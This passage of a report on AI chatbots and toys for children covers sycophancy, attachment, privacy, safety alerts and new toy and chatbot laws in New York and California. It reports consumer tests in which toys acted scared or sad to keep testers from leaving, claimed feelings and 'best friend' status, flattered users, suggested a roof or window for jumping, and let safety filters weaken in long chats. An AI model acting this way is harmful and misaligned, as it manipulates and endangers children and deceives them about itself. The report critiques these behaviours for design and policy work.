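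The chatbot can't avoid the issue by staying neutral, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. It should tell the boy that it's normal to find someone annoying, but that being shut out of a game in front of everyone probably hurt Sam. It could ask how he would feel if the others did this to him, and what exactly Sam does that bothers them. In the experiments, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person. The chatbot should also say that it has heard only one side, since it doesn't know for sure what happened.

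If the boy answers that all his friends think it was fine, the chatbot should keep its view, because their opinion adds no new information about whether Sam was hurt. But if he says that Sam keeps kicking people, the chatbot should change its advice. It is reasonable to keep away from someone who hurts you, and a teacher ought to know about the kicking. The chatbot should change its response when a child offers a relevant fact or a good reason, however timidly, but not when the child only insists.

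The chatbot should also be careful with praise. Telling the boy that he is kind for asking would be flattery if he only wanted agreement. If he decides to let Sam play tomorrow, the chatbot can praise that decision.

An AI system can do all this in a warm tone. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies affected people's judgement by endorsing what they had done, and that a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to this effect. But training a model to sound warm can also make it more agreeable. Children of the Digital Age's *What Happens When AI Always Tells Children They Are Right?* (2026) reports a study in which models trained for warmth were about 40% more likely to agree with incorrect beliefs.

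*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) recommends giving agreeable characters an instruction such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy". Such an instruction is easy to add but may not be enough. When Lee told one small model not to change its answer without a reason, the instruction had no measurable effect. Companies therefore need to test the finished product, in the character children will meet, with both a child who insists on a wrong answer and a child who is unsure of a right one.

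## How close a relationship should an AI system build with a child?

A friendly chatbot can tell a boy that he hurt someone without making the boy feel attacked. That may make him more willing to take its advice, and he may come back the next day because he likes talking to it. Whether this is a problem depends on what kind of bond forms and who benefits from it.

### From friendliness to dependence

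Friendliness is how a machine behaves, such as whether it greets a child by name and encourages her when she is stuck. Researchers can measure it without involving a child, by having people rate the machine's replies. Closeness is something the child feels, so researchers usually ask her about it. Children can report feeling close to a robot very soon after meeting it. After 15 minutes with Robovie, most said the robot could be their friend.

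Attachment takes longer to form. Psychologists use the word for a lasting bond with a particular person, usually a parent, whom a child seeks out when she is frightened and misses when they are apart. The best evidence of attachment to a toy would be how the child behaves after a nightmare, or when her parents put the toy away for a week. Surveys rely instead on what people say. In a poll of American adults by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), some users of AI companions said they would feel a personal loss if the AI disappeared.

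Dependence means that someone can't easily cut down, and that their sleep, schoolwork or relationships suffer as a result. Gallagher (2026), in *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI*, reports that 20% of young AI users in an American survey, and 42% of daily users, find it hard to stay away from AI. That result shows difficulty cutting down but not harm, since a child could also find it hard to give up a calculator without being harmed by using it.

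A three-year-old may be deeply attached to a cloth rabbit without coming to harm, while a teenager may depend on a homework chatbot without feeling any attachment to it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) advises parents to watch for distress when a child is separated from an AI toy and for withdrawal from family or friends. Withdrawal is the more worrying sign, because many children also get upset when they lose an ordinary toy.

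### How many young people use AI for company

Nearly half of American children aged nine to 12 have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). By 13, the minimum age on most popular chatbots, the figure is nearly three-quarters. These figures include children who use AI for homework, so they don't show how many nine-year-olds turn to it for company. NPR also describes a survey of 5,500 students aged nine to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used AI for schoolwork and also turned to it as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

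The widest survey, by Gallup, covers an older group of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, users were more likely to rate this companionship as medium than as high or low in quality. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who use AI for company also have a friend they can meet.

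Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17, reports a much higher figure. The wording may explain much of the gap. A teenager who once tried a companion app for fun has used an AI companion, but might not say she has used AI as a companion.

### Why the link with loneliness doesn't settle cause

In Gallup's survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. AI could have made them lonelier, perhaps by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. But the same pattern would appear if AI had no effect and lonely people were more likely to try it.

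Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones use an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the others. Of the 300 users, 100 (33%) are lonely, and of the 700 non-users, 100 (14%) are lonely. Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though using a companion has not changed how lonely anyone is.

Something else could also cause both loneliness and asking a chatbot for advice. Gallup found that young people without a trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have none of the kinds of friendship it asked about. A teenager in that position might be lonely and have nobody but a chatbot to ask.

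Following people over time shows which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), talking to chatbots did not make them less lonely. The researchers also tracked major life events, which matters because a divorce, for example, might make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a machine.

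The evidence on children is thinner. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist, told NPR that preliminary data suggest distressed children seek out AI and that the AI may make their distress worse. If so, the children most drawn to an AI companion may be those it serves worst. Measuring the effect properly would require an experiment that gave some children a companion and others a different pastime, but it would be hard to justify giving a lonely child a product that might harm her.

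### What toys said when testers had to leave

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AI toys by US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. The group bought four toys and could fully test three: Kumma, a teddy bear; Grok, a plush rocket unrelated to the chatbot of the same name; and Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen.

When a tester asked Miko 3 "Can I go now?", it showed a scared expression, covered its face with its hands and rocked as if shaking its head, then suggested another activity. When a tester asked how it would feel if they left, it said it would feel "very sad". Grok once answered "Oh, no. Bummer" and proposed doing something fun together. At other times Grok cheerfully wished the tester a great time, and Kumma said that leaving was fine and that it would be there whenever they wanted to talk.

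The robot Miko 3 responded to "I want to play with my friends" by playing a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues say it is unclear whether the company intended this to win children back. A fault seems at least as likely. When one of Common Sense Media's testers told Miko 3 that they were sitting down next to it, the robot treated this as a song title, and it later started playing "Mary Had a Little Lamb" without being asked. Either way, a four-year-old on her way out to play might stop to watch the video.

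These tests show what the toys can say, but not how often they say it. Murray and colleagues call the replies a sample and note that the same question could get a different answer each time. The testers were also adults, so the tests don't show whether a child would have stayed.

Common Sense Media tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, using accounts for children aged six to 13. When a tester expressed worry about using Bondu too much, it insisted "I'm real as your friend". When a tester ignored Bondu, it sent several more messages. Miko 3 agreed to talk all night. Some of the testers' prompts were leading. Few six-year-olds would confess a crush on Miko 3 to the toy, as a tester did, but asking a toy to stay up all night is a much more ordinary request.

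Companion apps for adults use similar tactics. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In more than a third, the app's reply was designed to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that it had more to tell them. In experiments with adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did, so a longer conversation is poor evidence that the user wanted one.

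Children may find these replies harder to ignore. Many children were too polite to correct Robovie, and leaving a toy that looks frightened probably takes more courage than correcting a robot.

### What closeness can do for a child

The hospital trial in Boston is the best argument for letting a child feel close to a machine, because a child in an unfamiliar hospital bed needs company. But a hospital worker trained to comfort children spoke through the robot bear in that trial, and a bear that runs on a language model might not do as well.

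A machine might also help a shy child practise, for example by letting her try several ways of asking to join a game without being laughed at. But the practice is only useful if she later asks real children, who will be less patient. A researcher quoted in Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) points out that real people say no and see things differently, and that a child has to repair the damage when she makes a mistake. A good practice partner would therefore have to refuse sometimes, or insist on having its turn.

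Children may work harder for a teacher they like. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved results in primary-school English lessons, but this doesn't show that closeness was the reason.

All three benefits depend on the machine being friendly, and comforting a child in hospital may require her to feel close to it for a few days, but none of them requires her to be upset when it is switched off.

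### What closeness can cost

Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, warns that AI toys displace time with people and play that uses all the senses (Michigan Public, 2025). The loss is much more serious if the toy replaces time with a brother than if it replaces a cartoon. Gallup's researchers say their data can't show whether AI companionship supplements human relationships or substitutes for them. An AI toy may also leave too little of the play to the child. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is 90% child and 10% toy.

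Children have always loved toys that couldn't love them back, so one-sided affection isn't harmful in itself. But a child decides for herself what a cloth rabbit feels and can change her mind, whereas an AI toy tells her what it feels, in words generated by a company's product. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) warns that young children may learn to trust such a toy as they trust their caregivers.

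Companies also have a financial interest in children's attachment. Common Sense Media found that some companies promote their toys as always available but limit free use to 30 hours a month. A child who loves the toy will be upset when the hours run out, and her parents can pay for more. Miko 3 rewards daily use with "gems", which children exchange for digital stickers. Its maker sells time limits as part of a subscription, but when Murray and colleagues paid for one and set a 30-minute limit, the robot carried on past it. The app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when they had used the robot for more than an hour.

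In Common Sense Media's poll, 56% of parents said they did not want AI toys to serve as companions and 22% said they did, while 70% said it was very or extremely important that the toys help their child learn.

An AI system for children should be friendly, and it needn't discourage a child who comes to feel close to it. Its makers shouldn't try to create attachment, and they should treat signs of dependence as a fault in the product, even if dependence increases sales.

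### Claiming feelings

When a Common Sense Media tester told Miko 3 that they looked forward to their chats, it replied that the chats made it "so happy". The company has no good evidence that the robot is happy, and a child will take the claim literally. Some philosophers think that AI systems might have feelings one day, or even now, but that possibility doesn't justify the reply.

Pretending is different when the child knows it is a game. A bear can play a grumpy pirate who hates baths, and the child can tell it to be a cheerful one. The bear should stop pretending when the child asks a sincere question or when the pirate's feelings would affect a real decision, such as whether she goes to bed.

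When a child says "I love you" to a toy, it should reply kindly and truthfully, without a lecture. It could say, "That's a lovely thing to say. I'm a toy, so I can't love you like your family does, but we can read another story." This answer is worth giving even though a preschooler may ignore the explanation in the middle.

### Saying "best friend"

Miko 3 comes with a card addressed to "best buddy", and Kumma's default greeting introduces it as "your best AI friend". Sometimes the child is the first to call the toy a friend. When testers said "I think you're my best friend", toys agreed, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026).

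"Best" is the more harmful word, because it ranks the toy above the child's classmates. Avoiding it won't stop children from feeling close to the toy, but the company doesn't need to encourage the ranking. If a girl calls the bear her best friend, it can say it's glad she likes their games (a harmless figure of speech, unlike a claim to be lonely without her) and ask whom she plays with at school. If she says "nobody", it should take that seriously and suggest she tell her teacher or a parent. It shouldn't use her answer as a reason to offer more of its own company.

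### Remembering

Common Sense Media lists memory among the features that create attachment, although van Straten's review found that memory had no effect on trust. But a tutor that forgets which fractions a boy finds hard will waste his time. Forgetting can also hurt a child. If a girl tells a toy on Monday that her dog has died, it shouldn't ask on Tuesday whether she has walked him.

Miko 3 had almost no memory in its ordinary mode. When a tester told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, the toy could not recall it. Murray and colleagues observe that this may make the toy less engaging, but also gives conversations fewer ways to drift towards unsuitable topics.

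A sensible rule is for the system to remember what helps with the task or prevents an unkind mistake, and to let the child and her parents see and delete the rest. It shouldn't use what it remembers to get her to come back. A Saturday morning notification that reads "You never told me what happened with Mia" works much like the companion apps' hints, even if it may sound caring.

### Asking the child to stay

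When a child says goodbye, an AI system should say goodbye too, without adding a question, as Grok did with "Catch you later, space explorer". The system shouldn't look sad, offer one more game or send messages to a child who has stopped answering. If a child asks to talk all night, it should tell her to go to sleep.

Politeness doesn't justify a toy saying "Oh, do you have to go?" the way a person might. A grandmother who says it has enjoyed the visit and knows when the child needs dinner, and neither is true of a toy.

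A toy that persuades a child to keep talking may also make her more likely to hear unsafe replies. In November 2026, US PIRG Education Fund reported tests of seven more chatbot toys, two of which gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) notes that these toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

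### Promising secrecy

A machine should never promise to keep a child's secret, because it usually can't. Curio, which makes the toy Grok, gives parents full transcripts and stores them for 90 days. Its privacy policy names four other companies that may also collect or hold children's personal information. Murray and colleagues warn that a child may tell such a toy a great deal without realising a company is behind it.

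The disclosure experiments showed that children confide in machines, so a toy has to warn them before they share a secret. It could say at the start, "Your mum and dad can read what we talk about." That may make some children say less, but this is acceptable because it lets them choose what to share. If a child asks the toy to promise to keep a secret, it can say that it doesn't keep secrets but would like to help, and let her decide whether to go on.

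### Reminding the child that it is a machine

Reminders can correct a dangerous misunderstanding. If a boy wants to skip a birthday party so that his robot won't be lonely, the robot should tell him plainly that it doesn't get lonely. When the tester raised a sensible worry, Bondu encouraged this kind of misunderstanding by claiming to be "real" as a friend.

Reminders that the system is a machine also have drawbacks. Children may trust it less, as they did in the Amsterdam experiments, which is useful if they had trusted it too much. But a girl who has just said that her uncle frightens her may take "I'm only a computer program" as a refusal to listen, and she may not tell anyone else. Children would also learn to ignore constant reminders.

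When an AI system tells a child what it is matters more than how often it does so. The system should tell her when they first meet, whenever she sincerely asks, and when she is about to act on a mistaken belief about it. If she is crying, it should first respond to what is wrong. It can explain its limits as part of the help: "I can't come and be with you, so let's think of someone who can."

### When an adult needs to know

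Most things a child confides in a chatbot don't need an adult's attention, such as being cross with her sister or nervous about a test. The chatbot should involve an adult when someone has hurt or threatened her, or touched her in a way she didn't want, when an adult has told her to keep a secret that troubles her, when she talks about harming herself or someone else, or when there is immediate physical danger. Miko 3 failed an easy case. When a tester posing as an eight-year-old asked where else to jump from, it suggested "your roof, or a window".

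Telling a child to "talk to a trusted adult" isn't enough if she can't think of one. The chatbot should ask who makes her feel safe, mention people outside the family such as a teacher or school nurse, and help her work out what to say first. It shouldn't assume the right person is a parent, since a parent may be the one hurting her. If she is in immediate danger, it should tell her how to reach the emergency services.

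The machine could also alert someone itself. None of the toys Murray and colleagues tested did this automatically. In Common Sense Media's tests, Bondu flagged statements about self-harm for parents to review, but it did not flag a conversation where it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals. Some of the alerts the toys did send arrived late.

Even a good alarm would produce mostly false alerts, because serious danger is rare. Suppose 100,000 children use a toy and 100 of them are in danger in a given week. An alarm that catches 90% of those children and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about one in 12 would be real. Sending every alert straight to parents would frighten many families, and would sometimes warn an abuser that the child had spoken. Trained people should check the alerts first and decide whom to contact. A company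 that can't afford to employ them shouldn't sell a toy that invites children to confide in it.

### Privacy from parents

Parents can reasonably receive full transcripts of a four-year-old's conversations with a toy, because she has little need for secrets from them and they can't protect her from the toy's mistakes if they don't know what it says. By nine or ten, she may want to complain about her parents without their reading every word, so a summary of topics and alerts about serious danger are usually enough. She should know exactly what they receive.

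Teenagers need more privacy, because without it some of them will not ask anyone for help. In a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries, 61% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with their parents, 51% with a chatbot and 37% with a psychologist, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*. A 15-year-old who wonders whether he is gay may have good reason to ask a chatbot before he tells his father. His conversations should stay private from his parents unless he or someone else is in serious danger, and the chatbot should explain that exception before it applies.

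Parents of younger children can make up for some of the lost detail by talking to them. But when Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged nine to 17, more than four in ten said that no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety. A child's privacy from parents doesn't justify giving the company more information, since a teenager who doesn't want his mother to read about his first crush probably doesn't want an advertiser to either.

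## Do present laws and company rules fit the evidence?

From early 2027, New York and California will ban the sale of children's toys with built-in AI chatbots. Both states have also passed laws about how a chatbot may treat a child, whether it is in a toy or on a phone. A ban on toys makes most sense if toys are riskier than screens, but a rule about behaviour can make sense either way.

### New York's toy ban

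Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on AI toys on 24 November 2026. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that it forbids companies to make, distribute or sell such toys for children aged 12 and under, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The five-year ban begins 90 days after the signing, on 22 February 2027 according to *AI chatbot toy ban* (The Dispute Index, 2026), so it does not cover toys sold for Christmas 2026. Hochul warned parents that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and talking explicitly, but only the second of these complaints is about persuasion.

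According to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026), the governor's office described New York's law as covering toys "with embedded or integrated AI chatbots", such as stuffed animals, dolls and robots that talk to children over the internet. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) is worded more narrowly. It defines a "chatbot toy" as a children's toy that contains an "AI companion", a term defined in an earlier New York law.

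That definition, in New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), covers AI that simulates a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The word "and" joins the three, so a toy that does only two is arguably not an AI companion. Miko 3, which had almost no memory in its ordinary mode, might therefore escape the ban.

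Other companies could switch off their toys' memory and make the same argument. That would remove a feature that may encourage attachment, but the toy could still tell a child where to find matches. The worst replies in the consumer tests had nothing to do with memory or questions about feelings. A court might read the definition more broadly, because the governor plainly meant to ban talking AI toys in general.

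New York's bill uses the federal definition of a toy, which is a product that the manufacturer intends for children aged 12 or under to play with. That probably excludes Nao, which its maker sells mainly to schools and researchers, so the ban wouldn't cover the robot used in much of the research on children. The definition also excludes phones, tablets and ordinary smart speakers, even if they run the same language model as a banned toy.

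Lawmakers presented the ban as a way to allow time for research. The original bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9408* (2026), required four state officials to report within four years on whether chatbot toys create emotional attachment, replace human company or have educational value. The sections listed in the amended bill no longer include this study, but New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, an announcement by the bill's sponsor, still describes a task force that will conduct it. If nobody has to do the study, lawmakers may know little more when the ban ends than they do now.

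The ban could hinder research. The original version forbids anyone to "distribute" a chatbot toy in the state and makes no exception for universities. If the final wording is the same, researchers in New York may be unable to run studies in children's homes that compare a talking bear with the same voice on a phone.

### California acted first

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's ban on 10 September 2026, more than two months before Hochul signed New York's. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The law, reproduced in *SB 867* (2026) by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, covers toys for children under 16 and expires on 1 January 2031. It gives no starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed in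 2026. In early December, Belsky's *When a toy becomes a friend* (2026) still described the ban as upcoming.

California's definition is harder to avoid than New York's. It covers a chatbot that gives human-like replies, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, even if it never asks about feelings. California's exemptions depend on both the type of machine and its behavior: they cover video game characters that talk only about the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion.

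Enforcement may be weaker in California, where people who suffer an injury can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 867*, 2026). In New York's original version, the attorney general can seek penalties without showing that a toy has hurt anyone, which makes it easier to act before a child is harmed.

Other attempts have made less progress. By June 2026, a Maryland bill to regulate AI toys had died, and a member of Congress had introduced a federal bill, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

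### New York's rules on conduct

In October 2026, New York enacted a separate law on how chatbots behave towards under-18s, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports. It requires companies to block features such as pretending to be a friend, according to Yanes (2026) in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. The bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation in writing or sound. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it will apply to AI toys about seven weeks before the toy ban does. It should also apply to toys that escape the ban because they have no memory.

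Several of its rules fit the evidence well. A chatbot talking with a child must not suggest that it has human emotions, make emotional appeals, engage in "flattery or sycophancy", or encourage the child to keep their conversations secret. Kumma's "best AI friend" greeting would probably break the rule against claiming a personal relationship.

Other rules in the bill are too narrow or too broad. The bill forbids unprompted questions about emotions, but in the Amsterdam museum experiment, ordinary questions were enough to raise children's trust in a robot. It also forbids chatbots from claiming a "professional relationship" or the role of an authority figure. This may help stop children from obeying a machine because it calls itself their teacher, but it could also make it unlawful for a maths program to call itself a tutor.

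The rule on memory is the most worrying. A chatbot may not use anything personal that a child told it in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. If a girl said on Monday that her uncle frightens her, and on Tuesday wrote only "It happened again," the chatbot could not use Monday's conversation to understand her. The bill makes no exception for safety and doesn't let parents turn memory back on.

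Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Common Sense Media supported the bill and that business groups objected to its scope. The objection is partly fair. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation, and even a careful company can't guarantee that a language model will never flatter a child, so some companies may decide it is safer to shut children out.

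New York already requires AI companions to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the reminder at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. The reminder may be spoken or written. A spoken reminder is better for a child who can't read, but it may still do little for children under about seven.

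### California's rules on conduct

California's equivalent is Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

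Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming emotions or a special understanding of a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. The chatbot also must not use "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which leaves room for honest encouragement. Requiring "reasonable measures" is fairer than requiring a language model to be perfect.

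Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot must also forget earlier conversations, send no notifications, and stop after an hour at a time or two hours a day. The memory rules are looser from age 16. For a child of any age, the chatbot may keep information needed for the child's safety, so it could use what the girl had said about her uncle.

Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But when the danger is imminent, the text requires the company either to notify a linked parent, provided that this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This flexibility is sensible because some children are in danger from a parent.

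The law is weaker on selling. It bars chatbots from asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", but a maths tutor chatbot can still recommend its premium version for other reasons. Companies may also show children labelled advertisements based on interests the children mention in the chat. This part of the law relies on labels, which did little to protect adults in the shopping experiment.

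Nor does a rule against flattery clearly cover a chatbot that accepts 54 as the answer to 7 × 8. New York's word "sycophancy" probably does, although the bill doesn't define it. The four state laws compare as follows:

| Law | What it covers | In force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's toy ban | Toys for under-16s that contain a companion chatbot | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
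| New York's toy ban | Toys for children of 12 or under that contain an AI companion | From 22 February 2027, for five years | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |
| New York's conduct law | Conversational AI used by under-18s | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Adam's Law (California) | Companion chatbots used by under-18s | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | Prosecutors and harmed children can sue |

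### Europe, Britain and UNICEF

The European Union's AI Act forbids AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers apps as well as toys. The European Parliament's summary of the Act gives the example of voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children, but the EU has no ban on AI toys as such.

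A toy that urged a child to climb out of a window would clearly fall under this rule. A toy that looked sad whenever the child put it down probably wouldn't, because each episode does little harm and it would be hard to prove that the episodes add up to significant harm. The rule therefore covers extreme manipulation but not most of the everyday pressure children may face.

The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation covers physical toys and requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental as well as physical health. The mental health requirement is closer to the concern about attachment. The regulation came into force in January 2026, but manufacturers don't have to comply until August 2030.

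In Britain, the data regulator's Children's Code has applied in full since September 2021. It covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, and includes a standard for connected toys and devices. Under the code, companies should not nudge children into giving unnecessary personal data or weakening their privacy settings. This would apply to a toy that coaxed a child into giving her address, but the code mainly concerns data, so it offers little protection against a toy that flatters her or changes her opinions.

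UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, published the third version of its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. The agency asks governments and companies to protect children's safety, privacy and development, whatever form the AI takes. The guidance has no legal force, but a country without its own rules could use it as a starting point.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, says they should help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In December 2025 the company added principles for users under 18, which steer the models away from romantic role-play with teenagers and towards encouraging them to seek help offline. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also tells them not to flatter users or encourage unhealthy reliance, and to persuade only by legitimate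 means, such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments.

These aims fit the evidence, but a model doesn't always follow its developer's document. GPT-5.2, for instance, sometimes gave in to the simulated students in the tutoring test.

Age limits leave a larger gap. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models, and Anthropic requires users of its own app to be 18. (Google has let younger children use Gemini since 2025, through accounts that their parents manage.) But a toy company can buy access to a model and put it in a toy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that three of the four toys in the 2025 consumer tests relied on some version of ChatGPT, and that companies market such toys for children as young as three.

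After those tests, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of Kumma, for breaking its policies. The suspension shows that a developer can enforce its rules on toy companies, but OpenAI acted only after outsiders had found the problem in a bear already on sale.

Toy makers' policies don't fill this gap. A privacy policy such as Curio's may tell parents which companies hold what their child says, but parents also need to know whether the toy will beg the child to stay. The Toy Association, the American industry's trade group, opposes moratoriums and prefers further study, according to The Dispute Index. That position would be more persuasive if the association's members stopped selling these toys to young children until the studies were done.

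### The case for stricter rules on toys

A three-year-old who can't read needs help to use a text chatbot, but she can talk to a toy on her own, and she can't read a written warning about it. She may also take a talking bear to bed, where no adult hears the conversation, while a tablet is more likely to stay in the living room. She can hug the bear, which might make her more attached to it. Its microphone may also pick up her brother.

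Parents may also be less careful with a toy. They know that the internet contains things unsuitable for children, but they expect a shop to sell safe teddy bears. The office of Senator Steve Padilla relies on this argument, pointing out that California already protects children from toxic substances and choking hazards in toys.

An inspector can also enforce a ban on toys without knowing who the users are, because a toy's packaging shows whom it is for. A company that runs a chatbot, however, has to find out which users are children, which may mean collecting more information about everyone. Adam's Law lets a company avoid this only by giving every user the protections meant for children.

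Most of these reasons concern the child's age and where she uses the machine. None depends on the toy's body making it more persuasive, so they hold even though direct comparisons of robots and screens give weak evidence of that effect. But the same reasons apply to a tablet app for four-year-olds that shows a cartoon bear and uses the same voice. A child can also take a tablet to bed, and it has a microphone and often a camera.

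How much a toy ban achieves therefore depends on what children use instead. Suppose that a share *s* of the children who would have had an AI toy use a similar chatbot on a screen, and that the screen version does *r* times as much harm as the toy. The ban then prevents this share of the harm:

1 − s × r

If 60% of the children switch to a screen that is just as harmful, the ban prevents 40% of the harm. If the screen is half as harmful, the ban prevents 70%. But if every child switches and the screen is slightly worse, the ban increases the harm. That is possible, since children in the Boston hospital trial tended to focus more exclusively on the tablet bear than on the robot. Nobody has measured the share of children who would switch (*s*) or the screen's relative harm (*r*), though *s* is probably low for three-year-olds, whose parents may buy an ordinary bear instead.

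### Ban, conduct rule or testing

A ban is the surest way to stop an AI toy from giving a small child dangerous advice, because the toy never reaches her. It also prevents problems that nobody has thought to test for, and it can work quickly. TechSpot reports that Amazon will restrict sales of AI toys wherever they are illegal.

A ban removes good toys along with bad ones. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the state would deny children "potentially beneficial technologies". For now, young children at home seem to lose little, because the best evidence of a benefit comes from the Boston hospital trial, where trained staff spoke through the bear. The loss will grow if companies learn to make safer toys, which is a good reason for the bans to expire.

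A conduct rule reaches further because it applies to the chatbot whether it is in a toy bear or on a phone. It can prevent emotional pressure and flattery while still letting children get help with fractions. But it is harder to enforce, since a breach may be a single sentence in a private conversation. It can also do harm when lawmakers forbid something useful, as New York's rule on memory shows.

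A testing requirement would make companies find dangerous faults before children do. TechSpot reports that NBC News shared its tests of AI toys with retailers, and that Amazon, Target, Walmart and Macy's then removed a talking toy cat that had described massacres. They acted without a ban, but the toy had already been on sale for children as young as three.

Testers need many conversations to find a rare fault. If a toy gives a dangerous reply in one conversation in 1,000, and 100,000 children each talk to it once a day, about 100 of them will get a dangerous reply every day. Yet a tester who holds 100 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing one, and needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance. Holding that many is practical if another AI plays the child. The test conversations also have to be long, because the toys' safety limits weakened as testers kept talking.

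Testing whether a toy persuades children is much more expensive than testing what it says, because it requires real children instead of simulated ones. If a toy's body makes it only slightly more persuasive, a study could need nearly 1,000 children to detect the difference. Few toy companies could pay for that, so a government or a group of companies would have to fund studies that the whole industry could use.

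Adam's Law already requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a chatbot, reduce the risks they find and submit to independent audits. But the law counts psychological harm only if it is severe, so a company doesn't have to check whether its chatbot slightly shifts the opinions of a million children. Every two years, the company must also run tests with children and parents to see whether they can find and use the safety features, but it doesn't have to test whether a child feels able to say no to the chatbot.

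A law that required testing toys only before they went on sale wouldn't be enough, because a company can later replace a toy's language model without changing the toy itself. California requires a new assessment after any substantial change to a chatbot.
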